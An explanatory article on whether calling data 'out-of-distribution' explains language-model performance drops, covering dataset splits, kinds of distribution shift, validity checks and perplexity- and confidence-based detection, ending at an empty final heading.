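# Out-of-Distribution as an Explanation for Performance Drops in Language Models, and What to Check First

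## What a performance drop is and why it is blamed on the data

A language model is a computer program that has learned the statistical patterns of text from many examples. Developers use such models for tasks that have a right answer, such as deciding whether a review is favorable, and grade them by how often they get it right. A performance drop is the difference between a model's score on its own test set and its lower score on other data for the same task. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies these systems, often explain a drop by calling the other data "out-of-distribution", meaning roughly that it came from a different source than the training data. Whether this label explains the drop is disputed.

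### Training, testing and the random split

Developers usually collect texts, attach the right answer (the label) to each one, and split the collection at random. They build the model from one part, the training set, and hold back the other part, the test set, until the end, for the same reason that teachers keep exams secret. If a student has already seen the exam, even innocently, a high mark is no longer evidence that the student learned the material, as *Language Models* (2023), an introduction for lay readers, explains. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace the norm to the late 1980s, when the US defense research agency DARPA, disappointed by earlier promises about translation and computer vision, began to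 require scores on held-out data.

A random split comes with the assumption that training and test items are independent and identically distributed ("i.i.d."), meaning that they are independent draws from one distribution. A distribution here describes how likely a specified way of collecting data is to produce each possible combination of text and label.

What a test score can promise follows from this. Take a model *f* and a test set of *n* texts, where *x<sub>i</sub>* is a text and *y<sub>i</sub>* its right label, and let the penalty ℓ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The test error is the average penalty:

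$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Developers really want the expected error, the average over the whole distribution, including all the texts that nobody collected:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(X), Y\big)\big]$$

Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which a model's accuracy on a test set is a valid measure of its accuracy on a distribution of texts. The test data must be independent of the model, so that nobody has trained on them; they must be i.i.d. draws from that distribution; and there must be enough of them. Under these conditions, 92 percent accuracy on the test set is good evidence that the model will get about 92 percent of further texts from the same distribution right, but it provides no estimate for texts from elsewhere. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, points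 out that a test set split at random from a collection is likely to underrepresent whatever the collection underrepresents.

For decades few people worried about this. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) describes how scores on random splits climbed. On GLUE, a popular suite of language tasks, scores rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 less than a year later. Then, in a series of studies, models with excellent test scores failed on text from another source, on longer sentences or on slightly reworded versions of the same problem.

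### One drop, several possible causes

Suppose a developer trains a classifier to sort film reviews into favorable and unfavorable. It gets 92 percent of held-out film reviews right but only 80 percent of restaurant reviews, a performance drop of 12 percentage points. The natural explanation is that people write differently about restaurants, for example using "unpredictable" to complain about a kitchen when the same word would praise a film's plot.

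But the drop is a difference between two scores, and anything that raises the first or lowers the second will produce it. Perhaps many film reviews appeared on the site twice, putting copies of test items in the training set and inflating the score of 92. The restaurant guide may count three stars as favorable where the film site did not. A script may cut off the restaurant reviews before their last sentence, which often contains the verdict. Or the classifier may have learned to rely on the names of admired directors, which worked well on film reviews but has little to do with reading a review. The restaurant reviews are "different data" in all these cases, but the language of restaurant reviewers did not cause the drop.

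A change of subject doesn't always lower performance much, either. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021), a classifier trained on IMDB film reviews lost 0.1 points on Yelp reviews of businesses, but 6.3 points on a second set of film reviews.

### The objection to "out-of-distribution" as the default answer

Elangovan, He and colleagues (2023), in *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization*, object to blaming the data first. In their view, "out-of-distribution" has become "the most commonly cited reason for generalization failure" when a model does poorly outside its official test set, although the field has no formal definition of the term for texts. They cite Arora and colleagues, who found "little consensus" on a definition. The makers of benchmarks, the public test sets on which researchers compare models, also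 usually don't state which wider population of texts a set represents. Elangovan and colleagues give GLUE as an example. Unless that population is defined, nobody can show that a given text belongs to it, so nobody can rebut the claim that the text lies outside it. Researchers also apply the term broadly. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) counts even adversarial inputs, texts that someone has altered on purpose to fool a model, as a form of distribution shift.

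Elangovan and colleagues argue that researchers look for the fault outside the model because it is hard to show how a neural network arrives at its answers. Blaming the data is also comfortable because it doesn't call the original test score into question. Elangovan and colleagues want researchers to first rule out causes inside model development, such as bugs, leaked test data, bad labels and shortcuts, which are rules that predict the label in the training data without doing the task. They accept that changes in the data cause drops, but argue that "out-of-distribution" is not always a sufficient explanation. In their own experiments, they found strong signs of an internal cause in one of three datasets, which was for a protein relation-extraction task.

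They give no count to support "most commonly cited", and the closest surveys don't measure how often researchers blame a performance drop on the data distribution. Hupkes and colleagues reviewed 449 papers containing 619 experiments, but they classified how researchers test generalization. They use the term "assumed shift" for studies that claim to test generalization without examining how the test data relate to the training data, and the share of such studies was growing in the years before 2022. They suspect that the main reason is the use of huge training collections, which are often not public. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022), which examined evaluations in 195 papers on language and computer vision, likewise found that the papers did not generally address uncertainty about data distributions. The complaint is therefore plausible, since a researcher who has never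 compared two distributions can't know that the difference between them caused the drop.

*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (August 2026) illustrates how much the label "out-of-distribution" can cover. It studies agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling other software, and a critic that checks their calls. On a set of tasks labeled out-of-distribution, the success rate stayed near 2 percent whichever safeguard the researchers applied. Only 27 percent of the failed runs contained an error of the kind the critic targets. Most failures came from broader weaknesses: malformed calls, invented tools, refusals to make a required call, and text where the software expected a number. The tasks were also much harder than those in the in-distribution benchmark, averaging 12.4 turns and running to as many as 32. Unfamiliar tools may have contributed, but an agent that cannot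 reliably format a call would probably struggle through 32 turns even with familiar tools.

### Internal and external validity

The framework Elangovan and colleagues propose comes from medicine, where researchers have long had to ask whether a result from one group of patients holds for others. Patino and Ferreira (2018), in *Internal and external validity*, explain it with a French trial on patients with early, severe acute respiratory distress syndrome, a form of lung failure. Patients ventilated face down for long periods were much less likely to die within 28 days than those ventilated on their backs (the hazard ratio, which compares the two groups' risk of death over time, was 0.39, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.63).

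Internal validity is the extent to which such a result is true of the population under study and not caused by errors of method, for instance in measuring outcomes or selecting participants. External validity is the extent to which it applies to other patients. The French result probably holds for early, severe cases in other intensive care units, but may not hold for mild ones. Patino and Ferreira add that without internal validity "external validity is irrelevant", and Elangovan and colleagues adopt this view. If the face-down patients had been healthier from the start, the trial would not have shown that position had an effect, and there would be no finding to apply to another hospital.

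Elangovan and colleagues describe a hypothetical team that wants to classify customer emails by sentiment and collects 500 from organization A and 500 from organization B. A gives better service, so its customers write happier emails, and A's emails contain the signature "FROM-ORG-A". A deep learning model reaches over 90 percent accuracy, while a simpler model built on carefully chosen semantic features reaches 75 percent. The deep model uses the signature as a key sign of a happy customer, whereas the simpler one looks for words such as "great" and "mediocre". Unaware of this, the team concludes that the deep model is better at sentiment analysis, even though it has tested its code and run significance tests.

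Suppose nine in ten of A's emails are favorable and nine in ten of B's are unfavorable. A model that looks only at the signature then labels 900 of the 1,000 emails correctly. A random split will not expose the problem, because the signature predicts the label as well in the test set as in the training set. If the model is then tested on emails from a third company, half of them favorable and none with the signature, it marks every one as unfavorable and scores 50 percent. The new emails are out-of-distribution by almost any definition, but that explanation misses the fact that the model was not classifying the first 1,000 emails by sentiment either. The team might have fixed much of the problem by deleting the signature line from the training emails.

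Not everyone would class this case under internal validity. The signature model can meet all three of Freiesleben and Zezulka's conditions, so its 90 percent is a good measurement of how it will do on further emails from the same mix of A and B. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021), a review of 107 survey papers on failures of evaluation, puts faulty code, wrong labels, leaked data and overused test sets under internal validity, but puts shortcuts under external validity, next to distribution shift. The classification depends on which claim the score is meant to support. The score supports a claim about emails from A and B, but no test on a third company is needed to show that it doesn't support a claim about skill at judging sentiment. The stricter reading of Elangovan and colleagues is more useful for tracing the cause of a drop, because developers can look for a shortcut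 in the model and the data they already have.

External validity is still important when internal validity comes first, and in medicine it may be the greater concern. *External validity of randomised controlled trials* (2005) reports that clinicians worry it is often poor, and that this perception has led to underuse of treatments that work. Part of the difficulty is similar to the one with GLUE. According to the *Checklist for the qualitative evaluation of clinical studies*, researchers commonly fail to describe the target population for which a study claims to hold.

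### The order of the checks

Elangovan and colleagues turn their principle into six questions about spurious correlations and noisy labels in the data, the variety and volume of the training set, how robust the training procedure is, what explanation methods show about the model's reliance on shortcuts, how the experiments are designed, and how well the test set exposes weaknesses. They concede that the first four are hard to answer accurately with present tools. Someone who needs to explain a drop quickly does better to start with the checks that take the least effort and are most likely to settle the question.

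The first step is to state which two distributions are supposed to differ, which takes only thought and is necessary for any claim about shift to make sense. The second is to check the code, the prompts (the instructions given to the model) and the scoring. Rerunning an evaluation with a corrected script takes little effort, and if the drop disappears, no further checks are needed. If it remains, the next things to check are chance, labels and difficulty, then overlap between training and test data, then shortcuts. An experiment to show that a change in the data caused the drop is worth designing only after these checks, and dividing the blame between model and data comes last.

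The checks come in this order partly because of the effort each one takes, and partly because each test assumes that the earlier faults are absent. A significance test on two scores assumes that the script computed both correctly. Estimating how many points of a drop come from leaked test items makes little sense if the whole drop could be due to chance. Researchers detect shortcuts by comparing a model's accuracy on original and altered texts, but a model that has memorized the originals may do worse on the altered ones whether or not it uses a shortcut. All of these faults can distort an experiment on the data. For example, if leaked items add five points to the home score, those five points will look like a drop caused by the new text.

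## What "out-of-distribution" means when the data are text

The standard definition of "out-of-distribution" is a single inequality. Yang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing*, a survey of the field, apply the term whenever the training data and the test data have different distributions:

$$P_{\text{train}} \neq P_{\text{test}}$$

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) uses the same inequality for machine learning in general. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, a doctoral thesis on shifts in text data, starts from the same definition but considers it "too broad to be realistic, let alone useful in practice". In Michel's counterexample, a task has two labels, and the new data reverse every label. The definition covers this case because only the distribution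 has changed, but a model that is perfect on the old data gets every new item wrong, and no model could do well on both.

### Three kinds of shift

To narrow the definition, researchers split the distribution into parts and ask which part has changed. Let *p* be the distribution behind the training data, *q* the one behind the new data, *x* a text and *y* its label. The probability of meeting a text together with its label factors in two ways:

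$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$$

Here *p*(*x*) is how often the text occurs, and *p*(*y* | *x*) is how likely each label is to be right for that text. In the other factoring, *p*(*y*) is how often the label occurs, and *p*(*x* | *y*) is how often the text occurs among all texts with that label. Michel describes the main shifts as the replacement of one factor while the other stays fixed:

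$$\begin{aligned}
\text{covariate shift:}\quad & p(x)\,p(y\mid x)\;\to\; q(x)\,p(y\mid x)\\
\text{label shift:}\quad & p(x\mid y)\,p(y)\;\to\; p(x\mid y)\,q(y)\\
\text{conditional shift:}\quad & p(x)\,p(y\mid x)\;\to\; p(x)\,q(y\mid x)
\end{aligned}$$

A translation system trained on news articles faces covariate shift when people use it on social media comments. The comments are more informal, but what counts as a correct translation of a given sentence stays the same. Elangovan and colleagues give the example of a sentiment classifier that associates "good" with praise but may fail on a newer term such as "heartwarming".

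Label shift can lower a score even if nobody writes differently. Suppose a classifier of film reviews recognizes 95 percent of the favorable ones and 80 percent of the unfavorable ones. It gets 92 percent right on a site where 80 percent of reviews are favorable (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 80), but 83 percent on a site where only 20 percent are. The nine-point drop comes entirely from the change in the mix of labels.

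The thesis illustrates conditional shift, which Michel calls "concept shift", with the detection of toxic comments. Outsiders have used words such as "queer" as insults, while some members of the groups concerned have reclaimed them, so the same comment may be toxic in one community and friendly in another. Two professional translators who follow slightly different conventions produce a milder shift of the same kind.

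These categories overlap more than the formulas suggest. Suppose a review that reads only "It was what I expected" is equally common among favorable and unfavorable reviews. It then has an 80 percent chance of being favorable on the site with 80 percent favorable reviews, and a 20 percent chance on the other site. A label shift therefore changes *p*(*y* | *x*) for ambiguous texts. It also changes *p*(*x*), because typical words of praise are rarer on the second site. Label shift differs from the other categories in that *p*(*x* | *y*) stays fixed. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* doesn't specify what stays fixed and describes covariate shift only as a change in *p*(*x*), so practically every label shift also counts as a covariate shift.

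The category of shift also depends on what the input *x* includes. Michel points out that even human annotators may be unable to judge a comment with a reclaimed slur unless they know who wrote it. If *x* is the comment alone, moving to another community changes the right label for the same *x*, which is conditional shift. If *x* also describes the speaker, the right label for each pairing of comment and speaker may stay the same while the frequencies of the pairings change, which is covariate shift. A researcher who reports covariate shift is therefore making a claim about both the new source and the information the model received.

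### Why a difference does not explain a drop

Tamang and colleagues write that a model trained in the usual way "will perform poorly" on out-of-distribution data. This does not follow from the inequality. If *R<sub>p</sub>*(*f*) and *R<sub>q</sub>*(*f*) are the expected errors of a model *f* on the old and the new distribution, and ℓ is again 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then

$$R_q(f)-R_p(f)=\sum_{x,y}\big(q(x,y)-p(x,y)\big)\,\ell\big(f(x),y\big)$$

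The inequality means only that some of the differences *q*(*x*, *y*) − *p*(*x*, *y*) are not zero. The error rises if texts the model gets wrong become more common, and falls if texts it gets right do. Suppose a classifier gets 95 percent of short reviews and 85 percent of long ones right. If 70 percent of the reviews are short, its accuracy is 92 percent. Accuracy falls to 86 percent if the share of short reviews drops to 10 percent, and rises to 94 percent if the share grows to 90 percent. Michel lists such changes in the mixture of groups as "sub-population shift".

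The inequality between *p* and *q* is also symmetric, but performance can drop in one direction and rise in the other. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* reports scores for SNLI and RTE, two datasets in which a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another. The accuracy of a model trained on SNLI fell from 90.1 percent on SNLI to 67.5 percent on RTE. The accuracy of a model trained on RTE rose from 75.1 percent on RTE to 82.0 percent on SNLI. The datasets differ from each other whichever one is used for training, so the difference alone can't explain both the loss and the gain. Both models did better on SNLI, which suggests that RTE is harder.

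It takes little for two collections of text to differ. If we split one set of film reviews at random and compare how often each of 10,000 words occurs in the two halves, about 500 words will appear to differ by chance at the usual significance threshold of 1 in 20. Collections from separate sources almost certainly have real differences. Arora and colleagues trained a simple classifier, which counts words and ignores their order, to tell pairs of datasets apart. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect separation, it scored at least 96.7 on all 12 pairs from different domains. Yet in three of those pairs, accuracy on the task was higher on the out-of-distribution dataset than on the in-distribution one. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that, under such a generic definition, "almost any sample can be categorized as OOD". Because nearly every pair of datasets differs in this way,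 the difference can't explain why a model fails on some datasets and not on others.

The definition compares two distributions, but researchers often apply the term to a single text. "I loved every minute of it" could come from either a film site or a restaurant guide. A very low probability under the training distribution is not enough to make a text out-of-distribution, because there are so many possible reviews that any particular one of a few hundred words is extremely improbable, including every review in the training set. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, note that treating points of low probability density as out-of-distribution is intuitive but has failed with deep learning models.

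A highly probable outcome can also be out of distribution. If a die lands on six slightly more often than on any other number, the most probable series of 100 rolls is 100 sixes, yet anyone who saw that series would suspect that someone had switched the die. In *the highest probability outcome can be out of distribution*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, a commenter explains this kind of suspicion by noting that results so favorable to the player are, as a group, so unlikely that cheating becomes the better explanation. The commenter suggests that people who call something out of distribution mean roughly "I suspect something else is at play here". This suspicion is reasonable, but it is a guess about another process, which someone still has to identify.

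### Definitions that contain the failure

Some definitions avoid emptiness by making a performance drop part of what "out-of-distribution" means. After giving the inequality, Yang and colleagues add that a text classifier is "considered OOD" if it does significantly worse on the new distribution "due to the distribution shift". The label now describes the classifier instead of the data, and it applies only if the shift caused a drop. It is then true by definition that an out-of-distribution classifier did worse because of the shift, so using the label as an explanation gives no evidence that the shift was the cause.

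Pokharel and Agrawal (2023), in *Estimating Semantic Similarity between In-Domain and Out-of-Domain Samples*, come close to the same circular reasoning. They trained models on 12 datasets for four tasks and tested each model on its own dataset and on two others for the same task. Because models usually scored higher on their own datasets, they conclude that performance can indicate reasonably reliably whether data are out-of-domain. In four of the 24 comparisons, however, the model did better on the other dataset. A model trained on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, got 49 percent right on that dataset and 84 percent on another multiple-choice set.

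Some of the drops in their results probably have nothing to do with language. A classifier trained on IMDB film reviews scored 87 percent on Yelp reviews of businesses but only 17 percent on SST-2, another set of film reviews. Training on SST-2 gave 21 percent on IMDB and 16 percent on Yelp, and training on Yelp gave 19 percent on SST-2. The researchers had balanced the two labels, so random guessing would score about 50 percent. A classifier that scores this far below 50 percent has separated favorable from unfavorable texts quite well but reversed the labels. Reversing its answers would raise the 17 percent to 83. Arora and colleagues report 89 to 94 percent for the same four pairings. The most likely cause is that the favorable and unfavorable labels were swapped in one dataset. Anyone who used low performance to identify out-of-distribution data would have mistaken this error for a large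 shift.

Definitions based on a model's confidence have a similar defect. Yang and colleagues also describe a rule that flags a text as out-of-distribution if the model's highest probability for any label is below a threshold. Under this rule, the same text can be out-of-distribution for one model but not for another, even though its origin is the same. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that there is no simple fix, since a classifier trained only on cats and dogs may assign a wrong label with high confidence to a picture of something else.

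### How usage varies

Pokharel and Agrawal show what happens without an agreed definition by comparing how 18 papers, most from 2022, use "out-of-domain" and "out-of-distribution". They find that in earlier work "out-of-domain" meant data from a related but different domain, while "out-of-distribution" could mean data collected at another time. The newer papers largely drop this distinction.

| Where the test data come from | Papers listed under "out-of-domain" | Papers listed under "out-of-distribution" |
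|---|---|---|
| Another dataset for the same task | 6 | 5 |
| Another part of the same dataset | 2 | 1 |
| Both arrangements | 2 | 2 |

Even these counts are approximate. Pokharel and Agrawal list two papers under "out-of-domain" that have "out-of-distribution" in their titles, and they use the terms interchangeably.

A drop in performance also means different things under these arrangements. When the new data contain labels that the training data lacked, a classifier limited to the old labels can't classify those examples correctly. Arora and colleagues built such a case from a news collection, treating the five most frequent categories as in-distribution and the other 36 as out-of-distribution. A classifier limited to the first five scores zero on the other 36, however the articles are worded. Earlier researchers had gone further and paired datasets for different tasks, such as sentiment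 classification and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Arora and colleagues exclude such pairs because users usually know what task a system is for.

*A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* classes adversarial edits as covariate shift, along with changes of domain and "debiased" data, meaning test sets built to remove a misleading pattern. All three change which texts occur, but developers can learn little about how a model will handle next year's reviews from a misspelling chosen because it fools that model. Michel separates "local" shifts, which come from transforming individual texts, from "global" ones that researchers can't easily describe that way, but concedes that the boundary is loose, because in principle a suitable transformation can turn any distribution into any other.

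For most large language models, nobody outside the developer can check whether *P*<sub>train</sub> differs from *P*<sub>test</sub>, because the training data are not public. Yang and colleagues describe two substitutes, artificial texts and texts that appeared after the model's training data ended (2021 for the first ChatGPT). A later date is useful evidence that the model has not seen a text, but weak evidence of a shift, because a film review published just after the cutoff may be much like those published just before it.

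### Attempts to repair the definition

Arora and colleagues try to make the term more precise by dividing a text's features into two groups. Semantic features φ<sub>s</sub> bear on the label, as "best" and "beautifully" do in a review. Background features φ<sub>b</sub> don't, as with "movie" in film reviews and "book" in book reviews. A change in the background features is a background shift, for example from IMDB to the book site Goodreads. A change in the semantic features is a semantic shift, for example when a system for booking flights receives a request for meal vouchers. Formally, they assume that the two groups are independent of each other and that only the semantic features depend on the label:

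$$p(x)=p(\phi_s(x))\,p(\phi_b(x)),\qquad p(\phi_b(x)\mid y)=p(\phi_b(x)),\qquad p(\phi_s(x)\mid y)\neq p(\phi_s(x))$$

From this they derive how likely each label is for a given text (∝ means "proportional to"):

$$p(y\mid x)\;\propto\; p(\phi_b(x)\mid y)\,p(\phi_s(x)\mid y)\,p(y)\;\propto\; p(\phi_s(x)\mid y)\,p(y)$$

The background term drops out because it is the same for every label. If the derivation holds, a pure background shift can't change the label predicted by a classifier with the correct probabilities.

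The derivation also assumes that the two groups of features are independent among texts with the same label, which the stated conditions do not guarantee. Suppose that half of all reviews contain "predictable" and the other half "unpredictable", and that 90 percent of the reviews with each word are about films and 10 percent about restaurants. "Unpredictable" is praise for a film and a complaint about a restaurant, while "predictable" is the reverse. The word and the subject are then independent. The subject alone does not predict the verdict, since half the reviews of each kind are favorable, but the word does, since 90 percent of the reviews with "unpredictable" are favorable. All the stated conditions therefore hold. If the new data consist only of restaurant reviews, the change is by definition a background shift, but the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the word falls from 90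 percent to zero. The classifier has to use the word and the subject together to get the label right.

Real text is full of such combinations, and the other conditions are also hard to meet. The probabilities in the formulas refer to the "ground truth distribution", not to any dataset. The signature "FROM-ORG-A" in the customer emails, for example, is a background feature under that distribution, but it predicts the label in the training data. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* adds a category of "biased features" for this situation. Researchers also sometimes disagree about how to classify a change. Arora and colleagues count randomly introduced spelling errors as background shift. The survey uses their scheme but counts a misspelled "wonderful" as semantic shift because the model has never seen the resulting word.

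Arora and colleagues say they separate the features for simplicity. They acknowledge that both shifts often occur together, and they classify each pair of datasets by the more prominent one. The categories help predict which detection methods will work, but they are less useful for explaining drops, because the losses of up to 22.6 points and the gains of up to 6.9 points all come from pairs in the background shift category.

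Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, argue that no single definition of the term serves every purpose. They criticize "difference-in-distribution" as a standard and distinguish transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. For a classifier of film reviews, examples could be film reviews with added typing errors (transformed), restaurant reviews (related), texts that are not film reviews (complement) and texts written by a program (synthetic). They worry that researchers may believe they have made progress on out-of-distribution data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases, so they offer a template for stating the scope of the shift being considered. The same reasoning applies to a performance drop, because evidence that typing errors hurt a classifier is no reason to attribute its failures to the language of restaurant reviewers.

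*A taxonomy and review of generalization research in NLP*, by Hupkes and colleagues, proposes a broader scheme. It sorts over 700 experiments along five axes: the motivation, the type of generalization, the type of data shift, the source of the shift, and its locus, or where in the modeling process it occurs. The types of data shift include covariate shift, in which the texts change; a shift in which the right label for a given text changes; "full shift", in which both change; and "assumed shift", which is presumed without being checked. The locus matters for language models because most have at least two training sets, a huge general one and a smaller one for the task. Restaurant reviews may be out-of-distribution relative to a task set of film reviews but common in the general set.

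Terminology differs between the schemes. Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" for what Michel calls "concept shift". Tamang and colleagues use "semantic shift" for a change in *p*(*y* | *x*), including the arrival of new classes, while Arora and colleagues use it for a change in the features relevant to the label. If a paper reports a "semantic shift" without a formula, the term could mean either.

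### The case for keeping the term

These objections apply when researchers use the term for datasets whose origin nobody has described, but the concept is still usable when the origin is documented. Suppose a team states that it drew its texts at random from all English reviews posted on one film site in 2025 and counted four or five stars as favorable. Another review drawn the same way is in-distribution, while one drawn at random from a restaurant guide is not, even if its wording exactly matches a film review. We can therefore tell whether a single text is in-distribution from the record of how someone collected it, but not from its words.

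This definition also excludes some cases. Two random halves of a collection are in-distribution with respect to each other, despite the 500 words that seem to differ, because the same procedure produced both. The definition is also testable. If one procedure produced two sets of texts, no classifier should be able to guess which set an unseen text belongs to more often than chance allows. And the definition isn't circular, because it doesn't mention the model or its score. A team can establish that restaurant reviews are out-of-distribution and then find that its classifier still classifies them well. The team can also collect a fresh sample by the original procedure and compare the scores on that sample, the old test set and the new source, as researchers have done with the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD.

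The term "out-of-distribution" can be exact when the data are synthetic. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) says that a mathematical description of out-of-distribution data for natural language "remains elusive", but that researchers can easily modify the distribution of the task in experiments with synthetic data. They know what changed because they wrote the procedure that generates the items. A procedure for sampling real texts plays the same role, but gives researchers less control.

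The defense succeeds, but it requires somebody to choose the boundary of the population, and that choice determines whether a text counts as out-of-distribution. A restaurant review, for example, lies inside "English reviews" but outside "English film reviews". Elangovan and colleagues suggest that a boundary may need to specify the language, whether the text is written or spoken, and the domain. They insist that researchers define it before they collect any training or test data. A team that draws the boundary after seeing the scores can always place it between the texts the model got right and those it got wrong, which makes the explanation circular again. Even a well-drawn boundary establishes only that the data differ, and researchers still need an experiment to test whether the difference caused the drop.

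### What a usable claim must state

A claim of distribution shift can explain a performance drop only if it describes both populations well enough for another team to draw more texts from each. Each description has to cover the source, the language, the period, the rule for selecting texts and the way annotators assign labels. If a developer keeps the training data secret, researchers can use the population behind the home test set instead. They should then state that they are comparing two test populations and make no claim about the model's training data.

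An out-of-distribution explanation must also name the factor that changed and the one that stayed the same, with evidence for both. A team that reports covariate shift should have the same annotators label samples from both sources under the same instructions, because the result could otherwise come from different rules for labeling three-star reviews. A team that reports label shift should count the labels in each source and check that favorable reviews are similar across the two sources, and that unfavorable reviews are too.

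Finally, the claim has to connect a particular difference to particular errors, because "restaurant reviews are different" is compatible with any score. A more specific claim is that the classifier treats "unpredictable" as praise, while restaurant reviewers use it to complain. This predicts which reviews the classifier will get wrong and limits how much of the drop the shift can explain. If accuracy falls from 92 to 80 percent and the word occurs in 3 percent of the restaurant reviews, it can account for at most 3 of the 12 points.

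## Measuring how far a text lies from the training data

Collection records can show that two sets of texts come from different sources, but not how far apart the sources are, and often there are no records. Researchers have therefore developed scores that require only a text and a model. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection computes such a score for each text and flags the text as OOD if the score falls below a threshold. Most of these scores use either a classifier's confidence or the probability a language model assigns to the text.

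### Confidence and perplexity

A classifier computes a probability for every label and outputs the label with the highest one. The confidence score is that highest probability:

$$s_{\text{conf}}(x)=\max_{k}\;p_{\text{model}}(y=k\mid x)$$

If a review classifier assigns a probability of 0.97 to "favorable" and 0.03 to "unfavorable", the score is 0.97. Researchers expect lower scores on unfamiliar text because models usually make more mistakes there, and a well-calibrated classifier is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. This reasoning is based on the assumption that performance drops, so low confidence on restaurant reviews is poor evidence of what caused the drop.

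The other score ignores the labels. A language model trained on the same texts as the classifier goes through a new text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and computes how probable each token is after the ones before it. For a text of *T* tokens, the perplexity is

$$\text{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big)$$

If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.01, their product is 0.0001, the fourth root of that is 0.1, and the perplexity is 1/0.1, or 10. Perplexity would also be 10 if the model gave each token a probability of one in ten. Taking the root averages over the tokens. Without it, long texts would nearly always look unfamiliar, because each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. The formula labeled "PPL" in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to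 Detect Them* lacks the minus sign, so it gives the reciprocal of perplexity, which is 0.1 in this example. High values then indicate familiar text, which fits the rule of flagging low scores.

Researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to judge a score without choosing a threshold. For every possible threshold, the curve plots the share of out-of-distribution texts that the program flags against the share of in-distribution texts that it flags by mistake. The area equals the chance that the score places a random out-of-distribution text further from the training data than a random in-distribution one. On a scale of 100, guessing gives 50, perfect separation gives 100, and a value below 50 means that the score tends to rank the texts the wrong way round. Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a high value shows that a difference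 is consistent but not that it is large. For example, if every film review scores 0.971 and every restaurant review 0.970, the AUROC is 100.

### Which measure detects which shift

Arora and colleagues compared the two scores on 14 pairs of English datasets. For each pair, they used the in-distribution data to train RoBERTa (110 million parameters) as a classifier and GPT-2 (117 million parameters) as a language model. They chose models of similar size so that size would not favor either score.

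Confidence was the better detector in the two pairs with a semantic shift, where the new texts belonged to unseen categories. Its AUROC was 78.9 on news articles and 88.8 on encyclopedia entries, compared with 60.2 and 75.4 for perplexity. Perplexity did better in 11 of the other 12 pairs, all of which were background shifts. The exception was a model trained on MNLI and tested on RTE. Both datasets pose the same task, and MNLI's sentence pairs come from several genres.

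This pattern fits the derivation by Arora and colleagues, in which the background features drop out of the probability of a label, whereas a language model has to predict every word. They confirmed that the features drop out by using artificial data, for which they could work out the ideal classifier. That classifier gave the background features a weight of exactly zero, so its confidence could not detect a shift in the background, however large.

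Both scores mostly failed on challenge sets, which are test data built to expose one suspected weakness. In one set, "and true is true" was appended five times to a sentence, and perplexity reached an AUROC of only 19.6. In another, the second sentence nearly repeated the first but contained an antonym, and the AUROC was 4.5. The language model assigned higher probability to the altered texts than to the originals because repetition is easy to predict. The alterations were still easy to detect, since a simple word-counting classifier trained on both original and altered texts scored 100.0 and 97.3 on these sets.

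### A detectable difference without a drop

Arora and colleagues also report accuracy, so readers can directly compare how easily a detector separates two datasets with how much accuracy drops.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC of perplexity | AUROC of confidence | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Yelp | 98.7 | 57.5 | +0.6 |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 97.9 | 66.2 | −1.8 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 98.9 | 85.9 | −9.3 |
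| SNLI | RTE | 94.6 | 78.7 | −22.6 |
| RTE | SNLI | 81.2 | 45.1 | +6.9 |
| MNLI | RTE | 68.0 | 76.5 | −8.3 |

A classifier trained on the film reviews of SST-2 got 93.8 percent right on that dataset and 94.4 percent on Yelp's reviews of businesses, even though perplexity separated the two datasets almost perfectly. This is probably because words such as "waiter" and "parking" are unlikely under a language model trained on film reviews, while the words for praise and complaint are much the same, so the change of subject need not affect the classifier. Perplexity separated SNLI from RTE slightly less well, but the classifier trained on SNLI lost 22.6 points on RTE.

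Accuracy can also drop when perplexity shows little difference between two datasets. Of the 12 background pairs, MNLI and RTE were the hardest to tell apart by perplexity, but accuracy still fell by 8.3 points. Even the large loss from SNLI to RTE may have causes other than unfamiliar language. SNLI has three labels and RTE only two, so the researchers had to merge "neutral" and "contradiction" before comparing answers.

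Over all 12 pairs, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.3 between the AUROC of perplexity and the loss of accuracy, and about 0.75 for the AUROC of confidence. Both numbers are rough because the pairs reuse the same six datasets, but confidence is clearly the better warning of errors. It is a worse measure of distance, because a classifier that handles the new texts well is as confident about them as about the old ones. The AUROC then falls toward 50, as it did for SST-2 and Yelp.

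### The wrong question

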